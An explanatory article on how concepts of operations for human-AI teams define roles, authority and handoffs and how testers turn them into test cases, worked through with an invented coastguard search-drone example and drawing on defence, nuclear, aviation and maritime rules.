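# Concepts of operations for human-AI teams and how they shape test design

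## What is a concept of operations, and why does a test of a human-AI team need one?

A concept of operations, or ConOps, describes from the users' side how a system and its people will carry out a mission in normal and abnormal conditions. A guide to writing one from the engineers' association IEEE (1998) traces the first documented use to a 1980 report by R. J. Lano at the American contractor TRW. When the system includes AI, the ConOps must also specify which tasks people and software each do, who may decide, when control changes hands and what happens when something fails. Testers need this information. For example, someone who tests a route-planning program without knowing whether a dispatcher will check each route cannot tell which of the program's mistakes would reach drivers.

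A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose work depends on each other. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection that calling AI a teammate misleads users about what software can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that the person is in control. The report keeps the word "team" because it draws attention to interdependence, but rejects the inference that team members have equal authority or responsibility. Calling an arrangement a team does not establish who may overrule whom, so the ConOps has to specify this for testers.

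### One term, several documents

In a military plan or order, the concept of operations is the commander's outline of how the units will achieve the aim, in what sequence and with what resources. An organisation-level concept is broader and usually lasts longer. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard on requirements, defines it as a broad statement of an organisation's assumptions or intent about an operation or series of operations, often found in strategic and annual plans. The standard uses a separate term, "operational concept", for the description of one specific system from the viewpoint of its users and operators.

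IEEE's 1998 guide treats "ConOps document" and "operational concept description" as synonyms, and both refer to a single proposed system. IEEE now lists that guide as superseded by the 2011 edition of the international standard, but many engineers still call the system-level document a ConOps.

US defence writers also use the term "concept of employment", generally to mean how a force will use a particular system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes informing the concept of employment among the aims of testing, so while testers work from the concept, its writers also revise it in light of test results. Usage of this term is loose too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists concept of operations and concept of employment separately among its abbreviations but defines neither in its glossary.

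A tester who receives "the ConOps" should therefore check which document it is. A coastguard's organisation-level concept might commit the service to automated image analysis to shorten searches at sea, but leave open whether an analyst will look at every photograph. Testers need to know that to design the test.

### From need to evaluation

Suppose a ferry sinks, and the coastguard photographs the sea from the air so analysts can search the photographs for life rafts. The mission need is to reach survivors sooner. The system-level ConOps describes how the system will help meet that need. A program called a classifier labels each photograph as showing a raft or not and moves the flagged ones to the front of the queue, but an analyst still looks at every photograph.

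Requirements come next. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. The coastguard might require that, with up to 1,000 photographs waiting, the analyst takes no more than 40 minutes to open nine in ten of those that show a raft. A test case turns this into something a tester can run. It specifies a starting situation (1,000 photographs, 20 of them with rafts, one analyst on shift), an event (the batch arrives), a measure (minutes until the analyst opens each raft photograph) and a pass criterion (18 of the 20 opened within 40 minutes). Evaluators then return to the need and assess whether crews would reach survivors sooner than they do now.

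Under IEEE's guide, users can ask for a "highly reliable" system and give their reasons without supplying numbers. The buyer or developer then has to quantify that request. A traceability record links each test to a requirement and each requirement to its origin. If the coastguard later decides that analysts will open only the flagged photographs, testers can use the record to find the tests that no longer match the need, even though the software has not changed.

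IEEE's outline for a concept of operations document begins with the current system, explains why the users want a change, and then describes the proposed system under almost the same headings. The account of the current system is a natural source for the baseline, the arrangement with which testers compare the team. (The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard uses "baseline" to mean a formally approved version of a configuration item, so a test plan can easily end up with both senses.) The outline then calls for scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of the system in use. IEEE asks for several variations of each scenario, including normal operation, heavy load and degraded operation, and suggests using the scenarios as a basis for acceptance test plans.

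The outline is dated. It divides people into "user classes" by responsibility, skill and mode of interaction, and treats software as a tool they use. It has no headings for how a person and a program divide authority or hand control to each other, so writers who follow it for a human-AI team have to add them.

There are two broad kinds of testing against these documents. Developmental testing checks the system, mainly against technical requirements, while engineers are still building it. Operational testing has people like the eventual users work with the system under realistic conditions, to find out whether they can do the job with it. DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guidance page from the Pentagon's acquisition university, makes the same distinction, linking test data to technical requirements in the developmental evaluation and to operational issues in the operational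 evaluation. For the coastguard, a developmental test might run the classifier and the queue software on stored photographs, while an operational test would need analysts on a night shift, with the radio on and a second search under way.

A realistic test reproduces more than physical conditions. For cybersecurity tests within operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists operators, maintainers, the help desk, training and tactics among the things a representative environment may include. Testers can reproduce such an environment only if someone has written down what it will be, usually in the ConOps.

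### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how closely a person is involved while an AI system works. A human in the loop must approve each action. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a decision aid whose recommendations a person accepts or rejects. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, like the guidebook's example of an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes during the task. These phrases make fewer distinctions than the scales of automation that engineers also use, and they can cause confusion.

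A phrase like "in the loop" describes a particular decision, but people tend to apply it to a whole machine, which can cause confusion. The coastguard's analyst is in the loop for the judgement on each photograph but not for the order of the queue, which the classifier sets without anyone's approval.

The arrangement can also change during a task. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle that navigates by itself on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room so that a remote operator can steer it past, then resumes driving on its own. Testing only the vehicle on clear roads and the operator at the controls would miss the handover between them, which is the most delicate part. The department tells testers to cover these transitions, and the case where the system relies on a person to step in and nobody does.

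### One classifier, three tests

Suppose the coastguard tests its classifier on 1,000 stored photographs, 20 of which show a raft. It flags 18 of the 20, and it wrongly flags 49 of the 980 empty ones. Its recall, the share of real rafts that it flags, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 18 in 67, or about 27 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94.9 per cent, which is lower than the 98 per cent a program would score by labelling every photograph "empty". The ConOps determines which of these figures should worry the coastguard.

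If the classifier only sorts the queue, its errors cause delays. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each photograph needs more than eight hours for the batch. If the flagged photographs come first, she sees 18 rafts within 34 minutes, spending about 25 of those minutes on the 49 false alarms. The two rafts the classifier missed are among the other 933 photographs. If these are in random order, she reaches a missed raft after about four and a half hours on average, some 17 minutes later than she would without the classifier. That delay is minor if she finishes the batch, but if her shift ends after four hours, each missed raft is more likely than not to stay unseen. The test therefore has to measure how long rafts wait to be seen, using real batch sizes and shift lengths.

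If the classifier instead advises the analyst, she sees its label beside each photograph and decides whether to send a helicopter. Her errors are the ones that count, and the classifier's mistakes matter only as far as they change her decisions. A raft missed by the classifier does no harm if she spots it anyway, but people may die if the label "empty" stops her from looking closely. Because almost three in four flags are false, she may also get used to dismissing them, including the correct ones. Running the classifier on stored photographs can't show how its labels affect her decisions. The test needs analysts who judge comparable photographs with and without the label, including enough photographs on which the label is wrong.

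If the classifier decides alone, a helicopter is sent for every photograph it flags. The same 1,000 photographs now lead to 67 flights, 49 of them to empty water, and two of the rafts get no flight. Low precision, a minor problem in the queue, could now exhaust the crews. Because nobody checks the classifier's decisions, the test has to measure both error rates across the operating conditions in the ConOps, such as fog, glare, darkness and high seas, and check what the system does with a photograph it cannot read. If the coastguard put an analyst on the loop with the power to recall a flight, the testers would also have to find out whether she notices a mistaken flight in time.

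### What a test of the classifier alone leaves open

Suppose the analyst finds 17 of the 20 rafts working alone, and the classifier finds 18. These scores don't determine how many they would find together. If she spots both rafts the classifier missed and accepts all its correct flags, they find 20. If she simply adopts its labels, they find 18. If she has learned from false alarms to dismiss its flags, but still looks less carefully where the label is "empty", they could find fewer than 17.

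The National Academies committee says that a team's performance is not an aggregate of its members' individual performances. It judges that a human-AI team will do better than people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. This is expert opinion, and no experiment supports the list as a whole. But all four conditions concern what happens between a person and a system, so a test that only runs the system on labelled photographs cannot show whether they are met. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that in military programmes, technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

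It is still worth testing the AI component on its own first. The Department of Defense compares an AI component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then again in flight. A run on stored photographs is cheap and can cover thousands of cases. If the classifier does badly on foggy photographs, the testers know to include some when they bring in the analysts.

Testers need the ConOps to design that second test. Without it, they must decide for themselves whether analysts see the labels, how many photographs a shift involves and who may recall a helicopter, and they may end up testing an arrangement that the coastguard never uses. The department lists incomplete, inconsistent or untestable concepts of operations among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems.

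## What must the document say about roles, authority and handoffs?

Suppose the coastguard now searches with four drones and wants one operator to supervise them all. The drones usually fly and examine their camera pictures by themselves, and the operator steps in when they need her. The ConOps must define the roles and authority of the operator and the drones, and how handoffs work, which are the transfers of control between the operator and a drone.

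### Roles

A role is a set of tasks, so its description starts by listing each task and who performs it. "Search the area" is too coarse, because it covers choosing a route, flying it, aiming the camera and judging what the picture shows. If the ConOps just assigns "searching" to the drones, and a drone films a raft without reporting it, testers can't tell whether to count that as the drone's error or the operator's.

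The ConOps also has to specify how many people are on duty and for how long, how many drones each supervises, and what else they have to do. An operator who also answers the radio will probably respond more slowly than one who only watches drones.

Testers also need to know how the operators are trained, so that they can recruit participants with similar training. Practice matters most for tasks that the AI normally performs. The National Academies committee cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as automation becomes more advanced, operators' contributions become more crucial, but they are less likely to have the manual skills to make them. If operators fly a drone by hand only twice a month, the ConOps should specify how often they practise.

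Backup duties specify who performs a task when whoever usually does it can't. If one drone's camera fails, another drone might cover its area, or the team might leave that area until later. If the operator falls ill, somebody else has to take charge of four aircraft already in the air.

### Authority

For each decision, the ConOps must name who may propose, approve, carry out, veto or override an action, because a sentence such as "the operator remains in control" is too vague to test.

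Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If a drone needs approval to descend, it stays at its current height until she agrees. If she only has a veto, the drone announces the descent, waits, and goes down unless she objects, even if she is silent because she is busy with another drone. An override lets her stop or change something the drone is already doing.

Authority can also depend on circumstances. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes authority over the flight path from the pilot for a few seconds when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A ConOps for such a system has to state the exact condition that gives the system authority and the condition that returns it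 to the pilot. A ConOps should also state whose decision prevails when two people disagree, for example when a duty officer wants a drone to stay and the operator wants to bring it home.

### Handoffs

A handoff needs a trigger that testers can reproduce. "When the drone is unsure" will not do until someone has defined how unsure.

The ConOps also has to specify who can initiate a change in the division of work. Engineers call automation "adaptive" if the system makes the change and "adaptable" if the person does. According to a 2021 review by Calhoun, cited by the National Academies committee, studies comparing the two generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, task performance and users' preferences. However, there were few such studies, and an operator can be too busy to make the change herself. For the search drones, it makes sense to allow both, so that a drone can request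 that the operator take control and she can also take it without a request.

Whoever receives control needs information. An operator who has been watching the first drone may know little about the third, so a request to take over the third should include its position, height and battery charge, and the reason for the handover.

The time allowed for an operator to answer a request has to fit the workload. Suppose she supervises four drones, each drone asks for help six times an hour, and each request takes her 90 seconds. She then spends 36 minutes of every hour on requests. If she finishes each request before starting the next, one that arrives while she is busy has nearly a four in five chance of waiting longer than 20 seconds. A 20-second limit might therefore look generous in a test with one drone but fail routinely with four. Testers have to measure how long people actually take to regain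 control.

Both sides must then confirm who has control. Without confirmation, the operator and the drone might both try to steer, or neither might. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects hundreds of requirements for people and robots that work together. One, from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard, requires a system to indicate whether it or the operator is expected to perform a particular operation at a specific time.

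Finally, the ConOps needs a fallback for failed handoffs, and it has to work across all operating conditions. Hovering, for example, is reasonable for a drone with a full battery but a poor choice when the battery is nearly empty. The ConOps must also specify how the fallback ends. An ISO standard in the same collection requires a deliberate restart after a failure, from outside the space that people and robots share, before a robot resumes autonomous operation.

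### What regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written into law a list of what a ConOps must contain. The list is in Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors that the commission finalised in March 2026. The NRC (2026) counted 915 separate comments on the October 2024 draft.

The list stands in section 53.730(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. It applies to companies that hold or seek an operating licence under Part 53. Their ConOps must address seven items:

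- the plant's goals
- the roles and responsibilities of operating personnel and automation, or any combination of them
- staffing, qualifications and training
- the management of normal operations
- the management of off-normal conditions and emergencies
- the management of maintenance and modifications
- the management of tests, inspections and surveillances.

The clause covers roles well, though it refers to automation in general and does not single out AI. It has no item for authority, and it would cover handoffs only as part of normal operations or emergencies. Other paragraphs in the same section fill some of the gap. Applicants must describe which safety functions they assign to human action, to automation and to features of the plant. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed, which settles who holds the most important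 override. Where safety depends on operators' actions during an event, the applicant must also support its proposed staffing with human factors analyses, and the NRC must approve the staffing plan.

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies aviation AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

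| EASA level | What the AI system does | User's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting incoming information |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user to choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, while the user can check and override everything | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
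| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions with relative independence, and can change the division of tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Acts by itself, and the user can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Acts with no user involved | None | None given |

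The difference between cooperation and collaboration affects what testers have to cover. In cooperation, the system helps the user reach her own goal, and the designers fix in advance which tasks the system does at each stage. In collaboration, the user and the system work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go, so testers also have to examine the reassignments.

EASA expects the ConOps to list the users with their roles and expertise, their goals and main tasks, the division of tasks, the operating conditions, and the risks already identified. The ConOps must also include scenarios in which the AI performs badly. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) presents such a ConOps for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. This ConOps follows the IEEE outline but adds a part on who performs which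 task.

A system's EASA level doesn't change during a flight. It reflects the system's highest capability, and an applicant who is in doubt should assume the higher level. The search drones' operator may take control at any time, which suggests level 2. But with four drones she can hardly check every change of route, and in practice she would mostly react to alerts, which is closer to level 3A. The 2024 paper has no guidance for level 3.

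EASA is still filling that gap. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper that covers level 3, and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each branch of aviation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described both the third issue and the specifications as proposals. The same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

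The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the date the non-mandatory code took effect. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of an advanced draft, notes that the code also covers such ships when they have a crew on board. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. A ConOps would still have to explain how a master on land learns of a problem and what she can do about it.

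### Two ways to divide the work

These rules don't cover which tasks to give the AI. One long-established way to decide is to use levels of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described a scale of ten levels. In the version engineers usually cite, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

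A single automation rating describes few systems well, because a system can gather information automatically and still leave the decision to a person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. EASA based its levels on this model. A search drone that films by itself, usually classifies objects by itself and needs approval to descend would score high on the first two functions and lower on the others.

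Critics of such scales, including the Pentagon's Defense Science Board in 2012, object that the scales lack a scientific basis and fix the division of work in advance. They also say the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if handing over a task didn't change it. David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied in 2018 that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, that the level can change during a task, and that designers must decide how much to automate anyway. They also argued that levels help predict how automation affects people's workload, performance and grasp of the situation.

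The experiments that the National Academies committee reviews give that last reply some support. They link higher levels of automation to people losing track of what is happening. Intermediate levels helped compared with full automation, but generally not enough to make up for the loss. A designer can therefore infer from the level of automation that the operator may not be ready to take over, but she learns little from it about what to build so that the operator will be ready.

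Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a method called coactive design for that purpose. They start from interdependence, the ways in which team members rely on each other during a task. The designer makes a table with a row for each task and considers each member in turn as the performer. She rates whether that member can do the task alone, do it less than reliably, contribute to it or not do it at all. She then rates whether the other member could help, and whether that help is essential or merely makes the work faster or more reliable. In a simplified form, with words in place of ratings, part of the table for the search drones might look like this:

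| Task | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the search pattern | Can do it alone | Can point out likely areas | Can do it for one drone at a time | Holds its height steady |
| Tell whether an object is a person | Unreliable in glare or among debris | Judges the picture | Reliable with a close, steady picture | Circles the object and keeps the camera on it |
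| Avoid another drone | Can do it alone | Cannot react in time | Unreliable, because she can't follow four paths | Warns her and steers away |

Each kind of support creates requirements. To help identify an object, the operator has to see what the drone sees, know what it will do next and be able to direct it. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. Specifying only a level of automation would leave them out, because two drones could both work at level 5, needing approval to descend, while only one keeps its camera on the object as the operator decides.

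EASA's paper seems to rule out this kind of sharing, because it does not allow a task to belong to both the user and the AI. In practice, dividing the task further can resolve the conflict, so that the drone aims the camera and the operator judges the picture.

Coactive design has weaknesses too. A table with hundreds of rows takes a lot of work, and early in a project the ratings are guesses about a system that doesn't exist yet. The table also shows who is able to do a task, but not who is authorized to do it. Defenders can answer that designers make the same guesses, less visibly, when they choose a level of automation, and that they can correct the table as test results come in. The National Academies committee lists the approach among several promising efforts, which is weaker support than the experiments give to research on levels. A ConOps writer could use both methods, the table to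 find out what the operator and the drones need from each other, and the levels to identify where the operator is likely to lose track.

### Teammate or tool

Even if the operator and the drones support each other in this way, there is good reason not to call the drones teammates. Ben Shneiderman objects that the word misleads people about what software can do. Even EASA, which writes of "shared situation awareness" between a pilot and an AI system, says in a note that such systems do not really have situation awareness and that it uses the phrase for ease of reading.

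Other researchers argue that a team differs from a person with a tool because its members depend on each other, adapt their roles and pursue a common goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found that such definitions don't provide a usable way to tell the two apart. They cite two studies that both used the term "human-AI team". In one, a person and an AI system checked faces at the entrance to a building. In the other, two people and an AI system flew reconnaissance missions together. Of the 252 papers that remained after screening, Hughes and Habli set aside 111 because these used the term only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing how the two worked together. They sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, which differ in features such as who leads and whether members can swap roles. They doubt that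 findings about one type apply to another.

A ConOps that spells out roles and authority can leave open whether an AI should be called a "teammate". Using the word in training could still do harm if it led operators to expect a drone to notice their mistakes.

### Matching authority to ability and responsibility

In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how drivers and automated vehicles share control, proposed a rule for checking how control is divided. Nobody should have authority to do something they are unable to do, or be responsible for something they had no authority or ability to control. David Woods, who studies failures in complex systems, calls it a double bind when people are held responsible for an outcome they have no effective power to change.

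Formal permission to intervene is not enough to escape that bind. Suppose the drones choose their own routes and two of them collide. The operator was allowed to override either route, but the new routes appeared on her screen two seconds before the crash. She had the authority and lacked the ability. Under Flemisch's rule, the coastguard should either give her more warning or make somebody else answerable for the route changes, such as the manager who approved the planning software. (The drone can't be answerable, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation.)

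The rule can also justify giving authority to the machine. The collision-avoidance system in fighter aircraft takes the controls when the pilot has failed to avoid the ground and has little time left to do so. The IMO code sets the responsibility of an autonomous ship's master, so the ConOps has to give the master the authority and ability to match that responsibility.

Abilities change from hour to hour, which makes the rule hard to apply strictly. An operator is less able at the end of a night shift than at the start. If her authority changed every time her ability did, the team would have many more handoffs, and each could fail. It is simpler to keep her authority fixed and limit her workload and hours so that she stays able to use it. Either way, the ConOps depends on a prediction about what people can do, which testers have to check.

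### What existing requirements leave out

The study by Mavridou and colleagues suggests that a ConOps writer can find plenty of suitable clauses to copy from existing standards on some subjects, but very few on others. They took 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including ISO, NASA and FAA standards, and sorted them into 21 categories. They then tried the categories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields from healthcare to defence.

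In that second collection, Mavridou and colleagues found four requirements on overriding or shutting down a robot, three on starting or restarting it, one on recovering from a failure, and none on warning the user that a decision aid cannot handle a problem. They call this a genuine gap because all four subjects concern what a team does at the edge of normal operation.

Those numbers may overstate the gap. In the first collection, overrides and failure recovery had 11 requirements each, compared with 13 on who is responsible for what. About half the sources in the second collection were papers from one conference on human-robot interaction, and researchers who describe a prototype may not bother to specify how it restarts. Counts are also a poor measure of quality, since one well-written clause on overrides might be all that a standard needs.

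In both collections, requirements on how a robot reaches or stays in a safe state (28 in the first, 15 in the second) outnumber those on how the team recovers after a failure (11 and 1). A writer who relied on these collections would know that a drone should stop and hover when something goes wrong, but might find no example of how to specify who then decides what it does next. Requirements on monitoring the person are also scarce (9 and 15). All five experts the researchers interviewed considered such monitoring essential but difficult, because a robot can't easily tell whether someone has understood the situation.

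### A one-page ConOps for four search drones

The following ConOps is invented. If a drone's request goes unanswered, the drone stops searching and moves to a safe height, which reduces the time spent searching. The ConOps leaves some numbers to the developer, including how unsure a drone must be before an object counts as unclassified.

| Item | Concept of operations |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find people and life rafts in the sea after an accident. At present, one pilot flies one drone by hand. |
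| Operating conditions | Up to four drones, by day or night, in winds up to 12 metres a second and visibility of at least 2 km, in airspace closed to other aircraft. |
| Staffing and skills | One operator supervises all four drones for at most two hours at a time and has no other duties. She is qualified to fly the drones by hand and practises taking control every month. |
| Backup | A duty officer with the same qualification works in the same room. He relieves the operator if she asks or stops responding. |
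| Drone's tasks | Fly the search pattern at 80 m, keep clear of the other drones, classify objects, and report people and rafts to the operator. |
| Operator's tasks | Supervise the drones, answer their requests, judge objects they cannot classify, and report finds to the duty officer, who decides whether to send a rescue crew. |
| What a drone may do alone | Replan its route within the search area. It shows the operator the new route. |
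| What needs approval | A drone asks the operator before it descends below 60 m. |
| Request to take control | When a drone cannot classify an object, it stays near the object and asks the operator to take control. It sends its position, height and battery charge, and a picture with the object marked. |
| Fallback | If no answer to either request comes in 20 seconds, the drone climbs to its own holding height and holds there. The four holding heights are 90, 100, 110 and 120 m. A drone that loses its radio link does the same. It flies home when its battery reaches the reserve. |
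| After a fallback | The request stays on the operator's screen. The drone resumes its search only when she answers the request or tells it to continue. |
| Taking control | The operator may take control of any drone at any time, one drone at a time. The drone flies itself until it confirms that she has control. The others keep searching, and the 20-second limit still applies to their requests. |
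| Returning control | The operator returns control explicitly, and the drone confirms and shows its next route. If she only lets go of the controls, the drone holds its position and she remains in control. |
| Responsibility | The operator answers for what she approves and for any drone she controls. The coastguard's head of drone operations answers for what the drones do alone. |

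## How is the document turned into test cases?

Testers work through a ConOps clause by clause, looking for ways each clause could turn out to be false. In the search-drone ConOps, for example, a drone that gets no answer to a request within 20 seconds climbs to its own holding height and stays there. Turning that clause into a test case takes seven steps. In the steps below, any number that isn't in the ConOps is illustrative.

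1. Take one clause, and split it if it covers several things. This one covers a time limit, a climb and a hold.
2. State the claim so that it could be false. Here the claim is that a drone that has waited 20 seconds for an answer climbs to its own holding height and stays there, without coming close to another drone.
3. Find the conditions under which the claim could fail. If all four drones run out of time together, the one bound for 120 m may have to climb past others that are already holding at 90, 100 and 110 m.
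4. Choose an event to inject, which means something the testers make happen. They could set four objects adrift that the drones can't classify, so that all four ask for help within five seconds, and instruct the operator not to answer.
5. Choose a measure. The testers could record the time from each request to the start of the climb, the height each drone then keeps for two minutes, and the smallest distance between any two drones.
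6. Set a pass criterion. Every drone starts to climb 20 to 21 seconds after its request and then holds within 1 m of its own height, and no two drones come closer than 8 m. (The heights are 10 m apart, so two drones that each drift 1 m towards the other are still 8 m apart.)
7. Record the link back to the clause. The entry for the test names the fallback clause and the version of the ConOps that contains it.

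Finding the conditions takes the most thought, because few of them are in the clause. A slow radio link, for example, is easy to overlook. Suppose it delays every message by three seconds. The drone starts its 20-second count when it sends the request, but the operator receives the request three seconds later, and her answer takes another three seconds to reach the drone. She therefore has 14 seconds to answer, and an answer that looks prompt on her screen can arrive after the drone has begun to climb.

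In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a more systematic search. Analysts draw the steps that the person and the AI each perform, mark every point where one passes something to the other, and ask the same questions at each point. One question is how much the AI's output changes when its input changes slightly. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers but changes it so often that the controllers can't make sense of it in time. They might start to ignore the system, or follow it without understanding why.

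Asking the same question about the search drones reveals a possible problem. A half-sunk barrel might be recognisable in one wave and not in the next. If the drone withdraws its request and sends a new one each time, the 20 seconds start again and the drone may never climb. An experienced tester might have thought of this anyway. One invented example can't show whether the questions find more failures than experience does, but they take little time to ask.

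So far the test covers only the drone, since the operator has instructions to stay silent. But a drone in hold isn't searching, so the coastguard must be counting on her to answer most requests in time. To check whether she does, the testers can set the same four objects adrift, let her do her best, and measure the share of requests she answers within 20 seconds. The ConOps contains no figure for this share, so the coastguard has to supply one, perhaps nine in ten. It also needs a baseline to judge whether that is good enough.

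### Changes of mode

Tests of single clauses can miss problems that arise when a drone switches activities. Testers can look for these problems by diagramming the drone's modes and the transitions between them. A search drone has four modes: search, awaiting an answer, operator control and hold. In normal operation, the ConOps permits seven transitions with a clear outcome.

Three conditions could affect each transition: whether one drone or all four request help during the run, whether the radio link is good or poor, and whether it is day or night. That makes eight combinations for each of the seven transitions, or 56 in total.

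If 56 runs are too many, testers can use pairwise coverage. They treat the transition as a fourth factor with seven values and choose runs so that every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. Fourteen runs are enough here. This is the minimum, because each of the seven transitions has to occur at least once by day and once by night.

| Transition | What sets it off | First run | Second run |
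|---|---|---|---|
| Search to awaiting | The drone finds an object it can't classify | One asks, good link, day | Four ask, poor link, night |
| Awaiting to search | The operator refuses a descent in time | One asks, good link, night | Four ask, poor link, day |
| Awaiting to operator control | She takes control in time | One asks, poor link, day | Four ask, good link, night |
| Awaiting to hold | Twenty seconds pass without an answer | One asks, poor link, night | Four ask, good link, day |
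| Search to operator control | She takes control unasked | One asks, good link, day | Four ask, poor link, night |
| Operator control to search | She returns control explicitly | One asks, good link, night | Four ask, poor link, day |
| Hold to operator control | She takes control of a holding drone | One asks, poor link, day | Four ask, good link, night |

Pairwise coverage works for faults that appear whenever two particular values occur together, but some faults need three. In this table, a request runs out of time once with a single drone making requests over a poor link, and once with four making requests over a good link. No run combines a request running out of time with four drones and a poor link. That is probably when the operator will have the most trouble, so a sensible tester would add it as a fifteenth run. The table also lists only the different situations to test. How often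 to repeat each one, and with how many operators, is a question of sample size.

Four modes allow twelve possible transitions, and the table leaves out five. Four of those should never happen while the radio link works and the battery is above its reserve: search to hold, operator control to hold, operator control to awaiting, and hold to awaiting. Testers try to trigger these four. For instance, the operator lets go of the controls in mid-flight, and the drone passes if it keeps its position for a minute and she still has control. A lost link or a low battery can occur in any mode, so each needs tests of its own.

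### An answer after 20 seconds

The remaining transition, from hold back to search, can't go into the table yet. The ConOps lets a drone resume its search when the operator answers the outstanding request or tells it to continue, but it doesn't specify what happens to the answer itself if it comes after the 20 seconds are up.

Suppose a drone asks to descend below 60 m, and the operator approves after 23 seconds. By then the drone has reached 86 m and is still climbing. It could treat the approval as valid and descend, although she based her decision on information that is now out of date. It could return to its search height and ask again, which might take another 20 seconds. Or it could finish the climb before doing anything else. Telling the drone to continue has a similar problem, because it may resume its search beside the same unclassified object and immediately ask for help again.

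A tester can inject a late answer and measure the drone's response, but no clause in the document defines a pass. If she records whatever the drone does as the correct result, she turns the programmer's guess into coastguard policy. She should instead ask the coastguard to decide what the drone should do. The coastguard might add a clause under which an approval expires after 20 seconds and a drone told to continue skips the object and marks it on the operator's map. That clause would add an eighth transition and at least two more runs.

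### Starting from the accident

The late answer was found because the ConOps at least mentions late answers. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), can reveal problems that no clause mentions, because it starts from possible accidents. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Next they examine each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a person or a program might give the unsafe command anyway.

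*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a self-landing drone that abandons a landing although it has too little fuel for another attempt. Its software has no wind measurement from the landing site, so it takes sideways motion at altitude as a sign of strong crosswind there. A remote operator could order the drone to land anyway, but he has received a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, so he expects it to land and gives no order until fuel is low. A search for faulty parts would find nothing, because the program and the operator each act reasonably on different information.

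The method distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "take control of a drone", they might lead to these tests:

| How the command is unsafe | Search-drone example | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The operator doesn't take over a drone that is filming a swimmer, because three other requests are ahead of it on her screen | Make the swimmer the subject of the fourth request and time her response |
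| Given when it does harm | She takes over a drone whose battery is about to reach its reserve | Let the battery reach the reserve while she is flying, and record whether the drone turns for home |
| Too early, too late or out of order | She starts steering before the drone confirms that she has control | Delay the confirmation by three seconds and record what she does |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | She turns to a second drone without returning control of the first, so she can't take it over | Send a request from the second drone while she is flying the first |

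The battery test reveals another gap. The ConOps doesn't specify whether a drone that reaches its battery reserve still flies home if the operator is flying it.

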